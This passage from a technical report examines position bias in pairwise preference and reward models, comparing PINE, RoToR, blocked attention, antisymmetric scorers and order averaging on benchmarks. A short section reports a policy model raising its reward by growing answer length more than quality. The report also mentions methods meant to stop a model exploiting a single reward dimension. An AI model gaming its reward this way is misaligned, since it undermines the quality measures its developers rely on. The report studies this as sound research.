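| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The paper reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases, measured against the shuffled runs. But several shuffled runs score below both fixed orders instead of near their average. Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, the gain almost vanishes for Llama-3-8B and shrinks to 3.6 points for Llama-3-70B. It remains sizeable for the two strongest Qwen models, while Qwen1.5-72B loses almost 7 points. Across all of RewardBench, PINE is within two points of the fixed-order average for seven of the nine models. PINE reliably gives a response pair the same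 verdict in either order, but any gain in accuracy depends on the model and the task.

Judging a pair with this method took about twice as long as an ordinary run, although Wang and colleagues did not optimise their code. Running an ordinary model on both orders would take about as long. Some models also followed instructions less well with this method, for example by answering the user's question instead of comparing the responses.

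### RoToR, and what sorting leaves behind

In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) criticise PINE for changing the position numbers too often. PINE ranks the texts again for each later token, in every layer and attention head, so the model runs under conditions far from those of its training. The ranking can also produce ties, because attention scores without position information fall in a narrow range, and bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which most models run, can round different scores to the same value. With 30 documents in the input, only 17.3 scores were distinct on average. Tied documents may keep their original order, which breaks the invariance. Ties should be much rarer with two responses, but a single tie can make the result depend on their order again.

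RoToR sorts the texts once, using a rule such as alphabetical order that ignores their original order, and arranges them in a circle. For tokens inside a text, the numbering runs around the circle so that their own text comes last. Tokens after the texts all use the same sorted order.

With 30 documents and Llama-3.1-8B, RoToR answered about 59% of questions correctly, compared with about 54% for PINE, and ran 43% faster. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, it saved only 10% of the time and was slightly less accurate than PINE (62.8% against 63.6% on average over the orders). The unmodified model scored 65.5%. Yoon and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by taking the answer from whichever model was more confident, the original or the RoToR version. But this combination lost most of RoToR's robustness to order. It scored 68.5% in the initial order and 65.1% with the options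 reversed, nearly the same gap as the original model's.

With only two responses, RoToR and PINE treat the tokens inside the responses identically, because each response has only one other response to place before it. The methods differ only in which response they place nearer to the verdict. PINE places the one that receives more attention there, while RoToR uses alphabetical order.

Sorting the two responses before giving them to an ordinary joint model makes the verdict stable, but position can still affect it. The simplest version sorts them alphabetically, so the model sees only one order for each pair. If a comes first alphabetically, the logit for a over b is always s + t, and if b comes first, it is always s − t. In the earlier example, where s was 0.5 and t was 1.0, a would win whenever it came first and lose whenever it came second, so the position part decides the verdict even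 though the flip rate is zero.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, measured this effect in two language models that they had trained to choose among options sorted from A to Z. Sorting from Z to A instead changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's, but did not change accuracy. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DeciForm*, warn that zero flips alone do not show that an isolating design is better, because a jointly encoded but sorted list also produces none. A tester can tell the two designs apart by reversing the sorting rule. Blocked designs with shared positions would give the same answers after the reversal, because both responses are at the same distance and neither comes first.

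### Built in or learned?

A transformer has the two routes before training, but training determines how much they affect the verdict. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, separated the effects of architecture and training by comparing fine-tuning with and without shuffled options. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Laya places a marker before each option, passes the whole input through a bidirectional encoder, and scores each option from the vector at its marker. The scoring layers have no position information of their own, so order can enter only through the encoder's position encoding.

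The model answered 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options, each in several orders. It changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of them, which confirms that two-way attention alone does not make a model order-invariant. As the split into content and position parts predicts, the changes were concentrated where the model was unsure. It changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

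Khan and Logesh L then fine-tuned the model in three ways on the same 2,818 examples. With the options in their usual order, the flip rate fell to 11.4%. With the options reshuffled on each pass through the data, it fell to 7.2%. With all options starting at the same position and unable to attend to each other, the flip rate fell to 0.5%. Accuracy was between 86.0% and 86.6% in all three.

Most of the improvement from shuffled training therefore came from the training itself, probably because a model that is better at the task relies more on content. The extra effect of shuffling is less certain than the comparison of 11.4% with 7.2% suggests. Across training runs with different random seeds, the flip rates were 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 9.3% with shuffling, and were 11.4%, 13.8% and 8.6% without it. The means differ by 2.8 percentage points, and the ranges overlap.

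A second test gave the models options with identical descriptions, so that only position and the option's name could influence the choice. With 12 such options, the original model's most likely position had 4.9 times the probability of its least likely. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training, 1.4 after unshuffled training and 1.2 with shared positions and blocked attention. Although shuffled training had reduced the flips on real questions, it left a clear position bias, larger than after unshuffled training, that could still decide close cases.

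The dependence on order comes from both training and architecture. Training without changing the architecture removed more than half of the flips, so much of the dependence was learned, but in these experiments only a change to the architecture brought it close to zero. The correct options in the training examples were spread evenly over the positions, so these runs do not show what happens when the training labels favour one position.

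### From lists of options to pairs of responses

Maya a1 and Amit's paper both study models that choose among listed options, and Set-LLM and RoToR were not tested on response pairs either. The account of the two routes still applies to response pairs, because masks and position numbers work the same way whether a block of text holds an option or a response. The effects may differ in size, however. Laya cuts each option off at 48 tokens, while a response can run to hundreds, which puts far more distance between the first response and the verdict. Responses are also judged only relative to each other, whereas an option such as "billing" is right or wrong whatever else is on the list.

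For response pairs, the output also has to be tied to the responses themselves. If the network's state at the verdict token is the same in both orders, it has the same probability of answering "the first one" in both, but that answer refers to a different response after the swap. One solution is to compute a score at the end of each response and subtract one score from the other. The difference changes sign when the responses are swapped. The next section covers such antisymmetric output functions.

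Labels that stay with the responses when they are reordered, such as "Response A" and "Response B", also solve the problem, but they can introduce a new bias. Teng and colleagues kept the options in place and changed only their letters, which altered 9.1% and 14.0% of the answers of two untrained models. Moving the options while each kept its letter altered 12.0% and 22.7%. Position had the larger effect, but a design that removes the effect of position can still leave a preference for the letter A.

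### What blocking attention costs

Blocking attention between responses gives exact invariance in theory, but it also restricts direct comparison between them, which is the purpose of a joint model. Amit's design removes that comparison entirely, because each candidate's score depends only on the prompt and that candidate. The model then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the design would be a pointwise reward model that processes both responses in one run, and it could not represent circular preferences.

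Order symmetry alone does not force a model to score each option separately. Teng and colleagues prove that a model must use one separate score per option if it satisfies both order invariance and Luce's choice axiom, which states that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. A model that only compares two responses does not need to satisfy Luce's axiom.

Set-LLM lies in between. Its options cannot attend to each other, but the tokens that follow can attend to all of them, so the model can still compare them to some extent at the end. The same is true of Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method by McIlroy-Young and colleagues that blocks attention between options and gives them shared positions, without retraining. These late comparisons use vectors that the network computed for each text in isolation, so the vectors for A cannot reflect, say, that B reached a different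 answer at the third step of a proof.

The measured loss in accuracy from blocking varies a great deal between tasks, and it can be very small for choosing among options. Amit's three models were 0.3 to 3.1 points more accurate with blocking than without on the main test set, though each result comes from a single training run and ordinary causal models did better on some groups of two-candidate decisions. Teng and colleagues built a model in which no token can attend to two options. It scored 79.5% and 78.0% on two base models. Ordinary models trained on the same data scored 80.4% and 77.9% but changed about 7% of their answers when the options were shuffled.

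A transformer seems to need retraining after order is removed. Yoon and colleagues found that Set-Based Prompting reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 65.5% to 31.6%. Set-LLM makes similar changes but then trains the model, and it matched or beat the original model in 18 of 20 comparisons with randomly ordered options.

Blocking seems to reduce accuracy more on response pairs. Wang and colleagues compared PINE with Parallel Context Windows, a 2023 method that blocks attention between texts and gives them the same positions. Both methods are order-invariant, and neither involves retraining. On the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% with blocking and 73.4% with PINE, and Qwen1.5-7B scored 53.4% and 63.0%. Part of the gap may come from using a pretrained model in a way it was never trained for, so a retrained model would probably lose less accuracy.

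Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of blocking more cleanly by keeping the shared positions and changing only the mask. The two blocks they swapped were an image and a question about it. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 56.5% with attention blocked between them and 79.9% with two-way attention, compared with 79.3% for the unmodified model. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, two-way attention raised accuracy by 10.7 points on average but lowered it in one. An image and a question about it have to be interpreted together, while each response in a pair makes sense on its own. In this respect, judging a pair probably falls between this case and a choice among short options.

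The most informative test of the trade-off would be to retrain a joint preference model with two-way attention between responses. Wang and colleagues judged response pairs but did not retrain. Egressy and Stühmer did retrain, as did Amit, but both studies mainly tested choices among options. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that retraining could require little data and compute. They trained only small additions to the attention layers to make the redesigned model's answers match the original's, using about 1,600 questions in a single order each. Average accuracy across all their tests rose from 63.3% to 66.2%. The retrained models gave the same answer in every order on 98.2% of questions, compared with 73.2% for the unmodified models.

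### Rounding

Even a mathematically invariant design can give slightly different outputs in the two orders, because computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Swapping the responses changes the order in which an attention layer adds up their contributions, and the resulting small differences can build up from layer to layer.

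Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 75 questions described above. With shared positions and blocked attention, LLaVA gave the same answer in all 24 orders on 93.3% of the questions in bfloat16 and on all of them in 32-bit arithmetic. It also did so on all of them in bfloat16 when the software always added the attention terms in the same order, regardless of the order of the options. Neither 32-bit arithmetic nor the fixed summation order helped the unmodified model, which stayed below 50%. Egressy and Stühmer also evaluated Set-LLM in 32-bit arithmetic and saw no inconsistencies.

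Rounding may also explain the few flips that remain in other designs, such as the 0.5% in Maya a1 and the 0.1% to 1.2% in Amit's three models. Rounding differences are so small that they can change a verdict only when the two responses are almost exactly tied. Exact ties need a separate rule based on the content of the responses, because a program that picks the first maximum it finds would make the verdict depend on order again.

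## Scoring functions that are antisymmetric by construction

The designs in the previous section change the inside of the transformer. Developers can also leave the network alone and build order symmetry into the formula that turns its output into a score. Take any function f that reads two responses in a given order and returns a number, and define

g(a,b) = f(a,b) − f(b,a).

Swapping the responses exchanges the two terms, so g(b,a) = −g(a,b), and the probability p(a,b) = sigmoid(g(a,b)) obeys order symmetry for every pair. Both properties hold for any network f with any weights, including random weights before training. Rounding doesn't break the antisymmetry as long as each run is reproducible, because a computer's result for x − y is exactly the negative of its result for y − x.

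If f is the logit of an ordinary joint model, the position part t cancels and g is twice the content part s. In the earlier example, where z(a,b) = 1.5 and z(b,a) = 0.5, g(a,b) is 1.0 and g(b,a) is −1.0, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

The formula f(a,b) − f(b,a) can produce every antisymmetric function. If h is antisymmetric, choosing f = h/2 gives h(a,b)/2 − h(b,a)/2 = h(a,b). Using the formula therefore excludes only functions that violate order symmetry.

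Subtracting the score for one order from the score for the other requires a second pass through the network for every pair, during both training and inference. PairRanker already runs both passes at inference, since its default ranking rule sums these differences, but it trains on one order at a time.

Training g itself changes what the network learns. If a is the better response, training on a single order minimises −log sigmoid(s + t), which a change in either s or t can lower. Training g minimises −log sigmoid(2s), which doesn't contain t, so the network can't learn from the positions of the better responses in the training data. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, point out that with an antisymmetric ranker the more relevant document can come first in every training pair. An ordinary joint model trained on the same data would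 learn to pick whichever document comes first.

But because t has no effect on this loss, nothing keeps it small. Adding any symmetric function to f leaves g unchanged, so f on its own may strongly favour one position. A developer who has trained g therefore can't later skip the second pass by using f alone, whereas someone who averages the two orders of a finished joint model can go back to using a single order.

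### SortNet: symmetry in the weights

Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023), in *SortNet*, get both scores from a single run by tying the weights of a small network together. They built it to rank search results. Its input is a list of features of document x, followed by the same features of document y. The network has one layer of hidden units and two outputs, one for "x is better" and one for "y is better". Every hidden unit has a twin, and three rules link the weights:

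1. Whatever weight a unit gives to a feature of x, its twin gives to the same feature of y, and the reverse.
2. Whatever weight the first output gives to a unit, the second output gives to its twin, and the reverse.
3. A unit and its twin have the same bias (a constant added to the input), and so do the two outputs.

Symmetry follows from rules 1 and 2. When x and y are swapped, each unit receives what its twin received before, by rule 1, so the two exchange values. By rule 2, the first output then sums the terms that the second output summed before. The first output for (x,y) therefore equals the second output for (y,x).

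For example, suppose each document has one feature, with x = 2 and y = 1, and the biases are zero. A unit with weights 1 and −0.5 has the value 1.5, and its twin, with weights −0.5 and 1, has the value 0. If the unit and its twin have weights 2 and −1 in the first output, and −1 and 2 in the second, the outputs are 3 and −1.5. Swapping x and y changes the unit's value to 0 and its twin's to 1.5, so the outputs become −1.5 and 3.

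Swapping the two items swaps these outputs, but as probabilities they need not sum to 1. For example, a sigmoid turns 3 and −1.5 into 0.95 and 0.18. Reading the first output as p(x,y) would then give 0.95 in one order and 0.18 in the other, but order symmetry requires the second value to be 0.05. The verdict is still the same in both orders because SortNet picks whichever output is larger. Training with a squared error on the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) pushes the sum towards 1 but doesn't guarantee it.

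A final subtraction solves this. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes a version called CmpNN and credits it to Rigutini and colleagues, so the design predates 2023. CmpNN subtracts the second output from the first and passes the difference through one more activation. Since the second output for (x,y) is the first output for (y,x), the difference is the general formula f(x,y) − f(y,x), with both terms computed in one run. In the example, the difference is 0.77 in one order and −0.77 in the other, and a sigmoid turns these into 0.68 and 0.32.

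Tying the weights prevents a network from representing asymmetric functions but doesn't otherwise limit what it can approximate. Rigutini and colleagues prove that if ordinary networks with one hidden layer can approximate a function with mirrored outputs to any precision, so can networks with tied weights. They start from an ordinary network that approximates half of the target function to within ε/2, then add a twin for every hidden unit. The twins contribute what the original network would output for the swapped pair, with its two outputs exchanged. Because the target is mirrored, this is a second approximation to half of it, and the sum is within ε of the whole. Their sketch treats the two approximations as equal, which they need not be, but the errors still add up to at most ε. The construction doubles the number of hidden units, in effect moving the second pass, over the swapped pair,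 inside the network.

### DirectRanker, and what transitivity costs

The model that Köppel and colleagues propose, DirectRanker, is also antisymmetric, but it can represent much less. It runs the same network h on each document, subtracts one output vector from the other, and feeds the difference to a single neuron with weights w and no bias:

r(x,y) = τ(w · (h(x) − h(y))).

The activation τ keeps the sign of its input and satisfies τ(−x) = −τ(x), so r is antisymmetric. But a weighted sum of differences equals the difference of the weighted sums, so with u(x) = w · h(x) the formula becomes r(x,y) = τ(u(x) − u(y)), and each document has a single score u. The model is therefore also transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, then u(x) > u(y) > u(z), so x beats z.

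RankNet, an earlier ranking network, is the special case of DirectRanker where τ(x) = tanh(x/2). This function equals 2 · sigmoid(x) − 1, so the output is the Bradley-Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In this report's terms, DirectRanker is a pointwise reward model trained on pairs.

The single neuron at the end forces a ranking. A deeper network with no biases and only antisymmetric activations would also change sign with its input, but it would not have to be transitive. CmpNN does not have to be transitive either, because each of its hidden units can take input from both documents. Damke and Hüllermeier show that setting one half of each set of tied weights to zero reduces CmpNN to a DirectRanker, while non-zero values let it represent cyclic preferences.

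With cyclic preferences, order can matter again when the model ranks a whole list. A sorting algorithm compares only some of the pairs, and which ones it compares depends on the initial order. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the final ranking can depend on that order, even though every comparison is order-symmetric. Rigutini and colleagues tested this by sorting the same documents from different starting orders and with different algorithms. The rankings were usually identical, and the few others differed by only 1 to 5 positions in 1,000.

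### A symmetric kernel, compared with swapped data

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, provide a direct comparison between built-in symmetry and training on swapped examples. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Here each input is a pair of items. Starting from a kernel k for single items, Chau and colleagues use the following kernel for the pairs (u,u′) and (v,v′):

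k(u,v) · k(u′,v′) − k(u,v′) · k(u′,v).

Exchanging u and u′ exchanges the two products, which changes the kernel's sign. Every function this process can produce is therefore antisymmetric, meaning that its value at (u′,u) is the negative of its value at (u,u′). Pahikkala and colleagues (2010) derived the kernel by subtracting the features of the swapped pair from those of the original, as in the general formula. Chau and colleagues also prove, as a counterpart to SortNet's theorem, that with a suitable k the process can approximate any continuous, bounded antisymmetric function that approaches zero far from the data.

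They compared it with an ordinary Gaussian process that receives the features of both items in one list, trains on every comparison in both orders, and averages its two outputs. A third model gives each item one score. The table shows the percentage of held-out outcomes that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

| Data | Symmetric kernel | Swapped data and averaging | One score per item |
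|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 78 | 72 | 51 |
| Flat lizard contests | 83 | 78 | 80 |
| American football games | 59 | 58 | 51 |
| Citations between papers | 74 | 70 | 66 |

The symmetric kernel did better than swapped data on all four datasets, and the difference was significant on all but football, where a simple logistic regression with swapped data beat every Gaussian process, at 65%. The samples are small, however. The chameleon dataset has only 104 contests, so each test set had about 31, and a gap of six points is about two contests.

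It is also doubtful that the kernel caused the gap. Both models used the same standard k, for which the similarity of two combined feature lists is k(u,v) · k(u′,v′), the first product in the formula above. The function that the swapped-data model fits can be split into a content part and a position part, and the position part of the best fit is zero because every contest appears in both orders. Counting each contest twice doubles the weight of the data, but the content part has half the prior variance it has under the symmetric kernel, which doubles the weight of the prior, so the two effects cancel.

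If both models used the same length scale (the distance over which items count as similar under k), they would therefore find the same most probable function and pick the same winners. Chau and colleagues tuned the length scale for each model, so the measured gaps probably come from tuning it on duplicated data or from numerical approximations. The symmetric kernel's clearest advantage is that it avoids doubling the data.

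### The General Preference Model: one vector per response

SortNet and the Gaussian process start from ready-made features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built an antisymmetric score on top of a language model, which they call the General Preference Model. The language model reads the prompt and one response, and an added layer turns its final internal state into a vector v with an even number of coordinates, scaled to length 1. The score for a pair is

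g(a,b) = (R v_a) · v_b,

where R is a fixed matrix that rotates each successive pair of coordinates by a quarter-turn. R is skew-symmetric, which means that reflecting it across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. (Some papers write the score as v_a · R v_b, which reverses its sign and makes no other difference.) Training adjusts the vectors and leaves R alone.

With two coordinates, v_a = (a₁, a₂) and v_b = (b₁, b₂), the score is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. This is the general formula again, with f(a,b) = a₁b₂. For v_a = (0.8, 0.6) and v_b = (0.6, 0.8):

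- a against b: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28
- b against a: 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28
- a against itself: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The corresponding probabilities are 0.57, 0.43 and 0.50. Identical responses always tie, whereas one of the prompted judges described earlier called a tie on fewer than half of the identical pairs it was given.

Longer vectors span several such planes, and the model adds up the planes' scores. It can weight the planes differently, but it computes the weights from the prompt alone, so they are the same in both orders. The score permits cyclic preferences, since three responses whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle each beat the next. Bradley-Terry is a special case, because without the scaling to length 1, setting v_a = (r(a), 1) and v_b = (r(b), 1) gives the score r(a) − r(b). Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k coordinates can reproduce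 any antisymmetric table of scores among k responses. In practice they used two to eight coordinates.

The General Preference Model and a Bradley-Terry model were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B as the base model, average accuracy was 74.85% for the Bradley-Terry model and 82.29% for the General Preference Model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 90.56% and 91.90%. Both General Preference Model scores are for the best of four vector lengths, as measured on RewardBench itself.

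These results can't show that antisymmetry improves accuracy, because the Bradley-Terry model is antisymmetric too, so neither model has position bias. The models differ in the number of coordinates per response, the scaling of the vectors and the weights that depend on the prompt, and any of these could account for the gain. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary joint model with the same base and training data, which would be needed to isolate the effect of antisymmetry.

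### Successors and a disputed lead

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both models in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, and most of the gain on Gemma-2B disappeared. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, using the General Preference Model's best vector length in each paper.

| Base model | Paper | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
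| Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

Huang and colleagues tried only two and four coordinates, and the two papers' Gemma-2B results for those settings agree to within 0.7 points. Their Bradley-Terry results differ by almost five points, so much of the large original lead came from a weak baseline. On the harder RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses, the lead was 0.5 points with Gemma-2B, and with Llama-3.1-8B the two models were level.

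Huang and colleagues also object to the model's geometry, because two coordinates can't represent a cycle of responses together with another response that beats all of them. One response beats another only if the other lies less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle. The responses it beats therefore all lie within the same half-turn, so they can't form a cycle. Four coordinates are enough, because the cycle can occupy one plane while the dominant response wins in the other.

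Their theorem goes further and states that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single response. The proof doesn't establish this. It places the members of a cycle around the same circle in every plane at once and shows that no vector can then beat them all. But the same cycle fits into a single plane, as in their example with four coordinates, which leaves the other coordinates free to represent a dominant response. The proof shows that a model can arrange its vectors badly, which is a problem for training rather than a limit on what the model can represent.

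Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score difference to the vector score:

g(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + (vector score of a against b).

Both terms change sign under a swap, so their sum does too. A dominant response can have a high r. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model is a General Preference Model with slightly longer vectors and some fixed structure, so its benefit should come from making an overall ranking easier to learn. In a synthetic test with a cycle and a dominant response, it did learn faster than the General Preference Model and became more accurate. On RewardBench 2, it scored 57.63% with Gemma-2B and 70.95% with Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points.

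*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the General Preference Model as it is and changes how a language model learns from it. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt. In each plane separately, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven and rescales these averages so that every plane varies by the same amount. It then combines the planes into one reward. If training begins to concentrate on a single plane, a controller reduces that plane's weight.

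With three planes, the resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers with its own. A Bradley-Terry reward of the same size gave 41.92% with a standard version of the same reinforcement learning method. With one plane, the new method reached 44.21%. The score is antisymmetric with any number of planes, so antisymmetry can't explain the improvement from one to three. Umer and colleagues attribute it to separate measures of quality, which make it harder for the language model to raise its reward by exploiting just one.

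### One encoding per response, but no joint reading

The General Preference Model takes much less computation than a joint model when there are many responses to compare. PairRanker takes 110 runs to compare eleven candidates, while the General Preference Model takes 11, each on a single response. A few multiplications then give the scores for all 55 pairs. Applying the general formula g(a,b) = f(a,b) − f(b,a) to a joint network would also take 110 runs.

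The General Preference Model saves computation by processing the two responses separately. Blocked attention also computes the vector for a without using b, but a later token then attends to both texts. The General Preference Model has no such token, so each response's vector must encode everything that might matter in any comparison in a few coordinates. The theorem about antisymmetric tables guarantees that suitable vectors exist if they are long enough, but not that a network can compute them from each response alone.

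Damke and Hüllermeier's work on graphs suggests an intermediate design. Their network encodes each graph, such as the structure of a molecule, once, and a DirectRanker or CmpNN then compares the resulting vectors. A CmpNN on top of a language model would still need only one encoding per response, and it could learn how to compare the vectors instead of relying on a fixed R. But its input would still be only the vectors, not the words of the responses.

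It remains unclear how much accuracy a model loses on response pairs by encoding the responses separately. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compare only models that encode each response separately. A useful experiment would train three models from the same base and on the same data: an ordinary joint model, a joint model with the general formula, and a General Preference Model. Comparing the first two would show the effect of antisymmetry, and comparing the last two would show the effect of reading the responses together.

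### Consistent and wrong

Antisymmetry guarantees that a model prefers the same response in either presentation order, but it doesn't guarantee that the preference is correct. If g is antisymmetric, then −g is too, and it picks the opposite winner in every pair, so a model can satisfy order symmetry perfectly and still be wrong about every pair.

An antisymmetric score can also have a systematic bias towards a feature other than position. For example, the length of a minus the length of b is antisymmetric but always favours the longer answer. Zhang and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter models as rewards for training a language model whose answers initially averaged 1,959 tokens. After three rounds with their own training method, the average was 3,249 tokens with the General Preference Model and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The General Preference Model had the higher plain win rate, 41.54%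 to 38.56%, but the lower rate after a correction for length, 38.98% to 40.37%. Its reward apparently increased length more than quality. Umer and colleagues warn that their method will also amplify any biases in the underlying preference model.

A swap test can't find any of these errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, instead look for pairs on which several preference models disagree. They train language models to generate more such pairs as candidates for human labelling. In tests with a synthetic oracle in place of human preferences, this training raised the share of generated pairs on which the preference models disagreed strongly and their average prediction favoured the wrong response. They note that disagreement is only a rough guide, because all the models can agree on the wrong response.

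## What averaging and swapped training examples guarantee

A developer who already has a joint model can make its output order-symmetric by running it on both orders and averaging. When a comes first, the model gives a the probability p(a,b) of winning. When b comes first, it gives a the probability 1 − p(b,a). The mean of the two is

q(a,b) = (p(a,b) + 1 − p(b,a)) / 2.

Exchanging a and b gives q(b,a) = (p(b,a) + 1 − p(a,b)) / 2, so q(a,b) and q(b,a) add up to 1 whatever the model's outputs were. For two copies of the same response, p(a,a) cancels and q is exactly 1/2. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for general language models prompted as judges, and Chau and colleagues used it to make their model trained on swapped data obey order symmetry.

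### Probabilities or logits

Averaging the two logits for a also works, and gives s, half of the antisymmetric score in the previous section. Both kinds of average give the same winner, because the probability average q exceeds 1/2 exactly when p(a,b) > p(b,a), which is equivalent to s + t > −s + t, or s > 0.

The two averages differ in confidence. In the running example, where s = 0.5 and t = 1.0, q is 0.60 and the logit average corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The difference grows with the position part, t. The table keeps s at 0.5 and varies t.

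| t | Probability of a when first | Probability of a when second | Probability average q | Logit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Which average is better calibrated depends on what a large position part t means. If t adds to the log-odds without changing the model's judgement of the content, the logit average is right and q is too close to 1/2. If a large t means that the model has hardly compared the two texts, a value closer to 1/2 is justified. The outputs alone don't show which is true, but a developer can check both averages against labelled pairs.

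A third rule calls a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. It is also order-symmetric, but it discards the model's confidence. In the running example it gives a tie, although the model is more confident in a when a comes first (0.82) than in b when b comes first (0.62). If a model outputs only verdicts, not probabilities, q reduces to this rule, because one verdict for a and one for b average to 1/2.

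### What averaging gains

Let y be 1 if a is the better response and 0 if b is. The mean of two squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus the square of half their difference. Applied to the model's errors in the two orders, this gives

mean squared error over both orders = (q(a,b) − y)² + ((p(a,b) − 1 + p(b,a)) / 2)².

The first term is the squared error of q. The second is never negative, so the squared error of q can't exceed the mean squared error of the two orders. If a is the better response in the running example, the errors are 0.18 and 0.62, and averaging lowers the squared error by 0.048, from a mean of 0.210 to 0.162. If b is better, it falls from 0.405 to 0.357. The reduction is the same in both cases because the second term doesn't contain y, so a developer can calculate it on unlabelled pairs.

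Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove a general version for any symmetry that one can average over, such as image rotations. They split a predictor into a part that obeys the symmetry and a part that averages to zero, and show that averaging reduces the squared error by the mean square of the second part. They call the second part anti-symmetric, which is confusing for response pairs because a swap leaves that part unchanged. They also show that averaging gives the symmetric predictor closest to the original in mean squared difference. Both results require every order to be equally common among the inputs.

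The guarantee is relative to the mean error of the two orders, not the error of the better one. In the running example, if a is better, putting a first gives a squared error of 0.033, while averaging gives 0.162. A developer who always used the more accurate order would do better than by averaging, but would need to know the answer to tell which order that was.

Other losses behave similarly if they are convex, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two predictions is never above the mean of their losses. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove that averaging over a symmetry never raises the expected value of such a loss. Log loss, which charges −log of the probability given to the correct outcome, is convex both in the probability and in the logit, so both kinds of average satisfy the condition:

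| Log loss in the running example | Mean of the two orders | Probability average | Logit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a is better | 0.588 | 0.515 | 0.474 |
| If b is better | 1.088 | 0.910 | 0.974 |

Logit averaging has no such guarantee for squared error. Suppose a model gives the better response a probability of 0.002 in one order and 0.5 in the other, which are logits of about −6 and 0. The mean squared error of the two predictions is 0.62. Averaging the probabilities reduces the error to 0.56, but averaging the logits raises it to 0.91, because the very confident mistake pulls the average logit down to about −3, a probability of 0.05.

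Accuracy isn't convex, and averaging can lower it. Pairs with a stable verdict keep that verdict. A flipped pair counts as half a success in the mean accuracy, and averaging turns it into a whole success if s has the right sign and into a failure if it doesn't. With c for the share of flipped pairs on which s picks the right winner,

accuracy of the average = mean accuracy + flip rate × (c − 1/2).

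In the imaginary set of 100 pairs used earlier, mean accuracy was 65% and the flip rate was 30%. Averaging raises accuracy to 70% if c is two-thirds and lowers it to 60% if c is one-third. Accuracy stays at 65% under the tie rule, which gives half a point for each tie. Accuracy can also fall while squared error improves, as in the running example. If b is the better response, averaging reduces the squared error from 0.405 to 0.357, but the averaged preference is for a, so accuracy on that pair drops from one half to zero.

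How much accuracy averaging can add depends on why the verdicts flip. If s is close to zero, the model barely distinguishes the responses, c is probably near one half, and averaging does little more than make the guess consistent. If t is large, the model may have had a sound preference that its position bias outweighed, and averaging recovers it.

### One offset for every pair

If t were the same for every pair, a developer could estimate it once, subtract it from every logit and do without the second run. Statisticians worked this out for human judges long ago. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the examples of a taster who prefers a sample simply because it came first, and of a team that wins more often at home. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to such cases by multiplying the worth of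 the first item by a constant γ:

P(i beats j, with i first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ).

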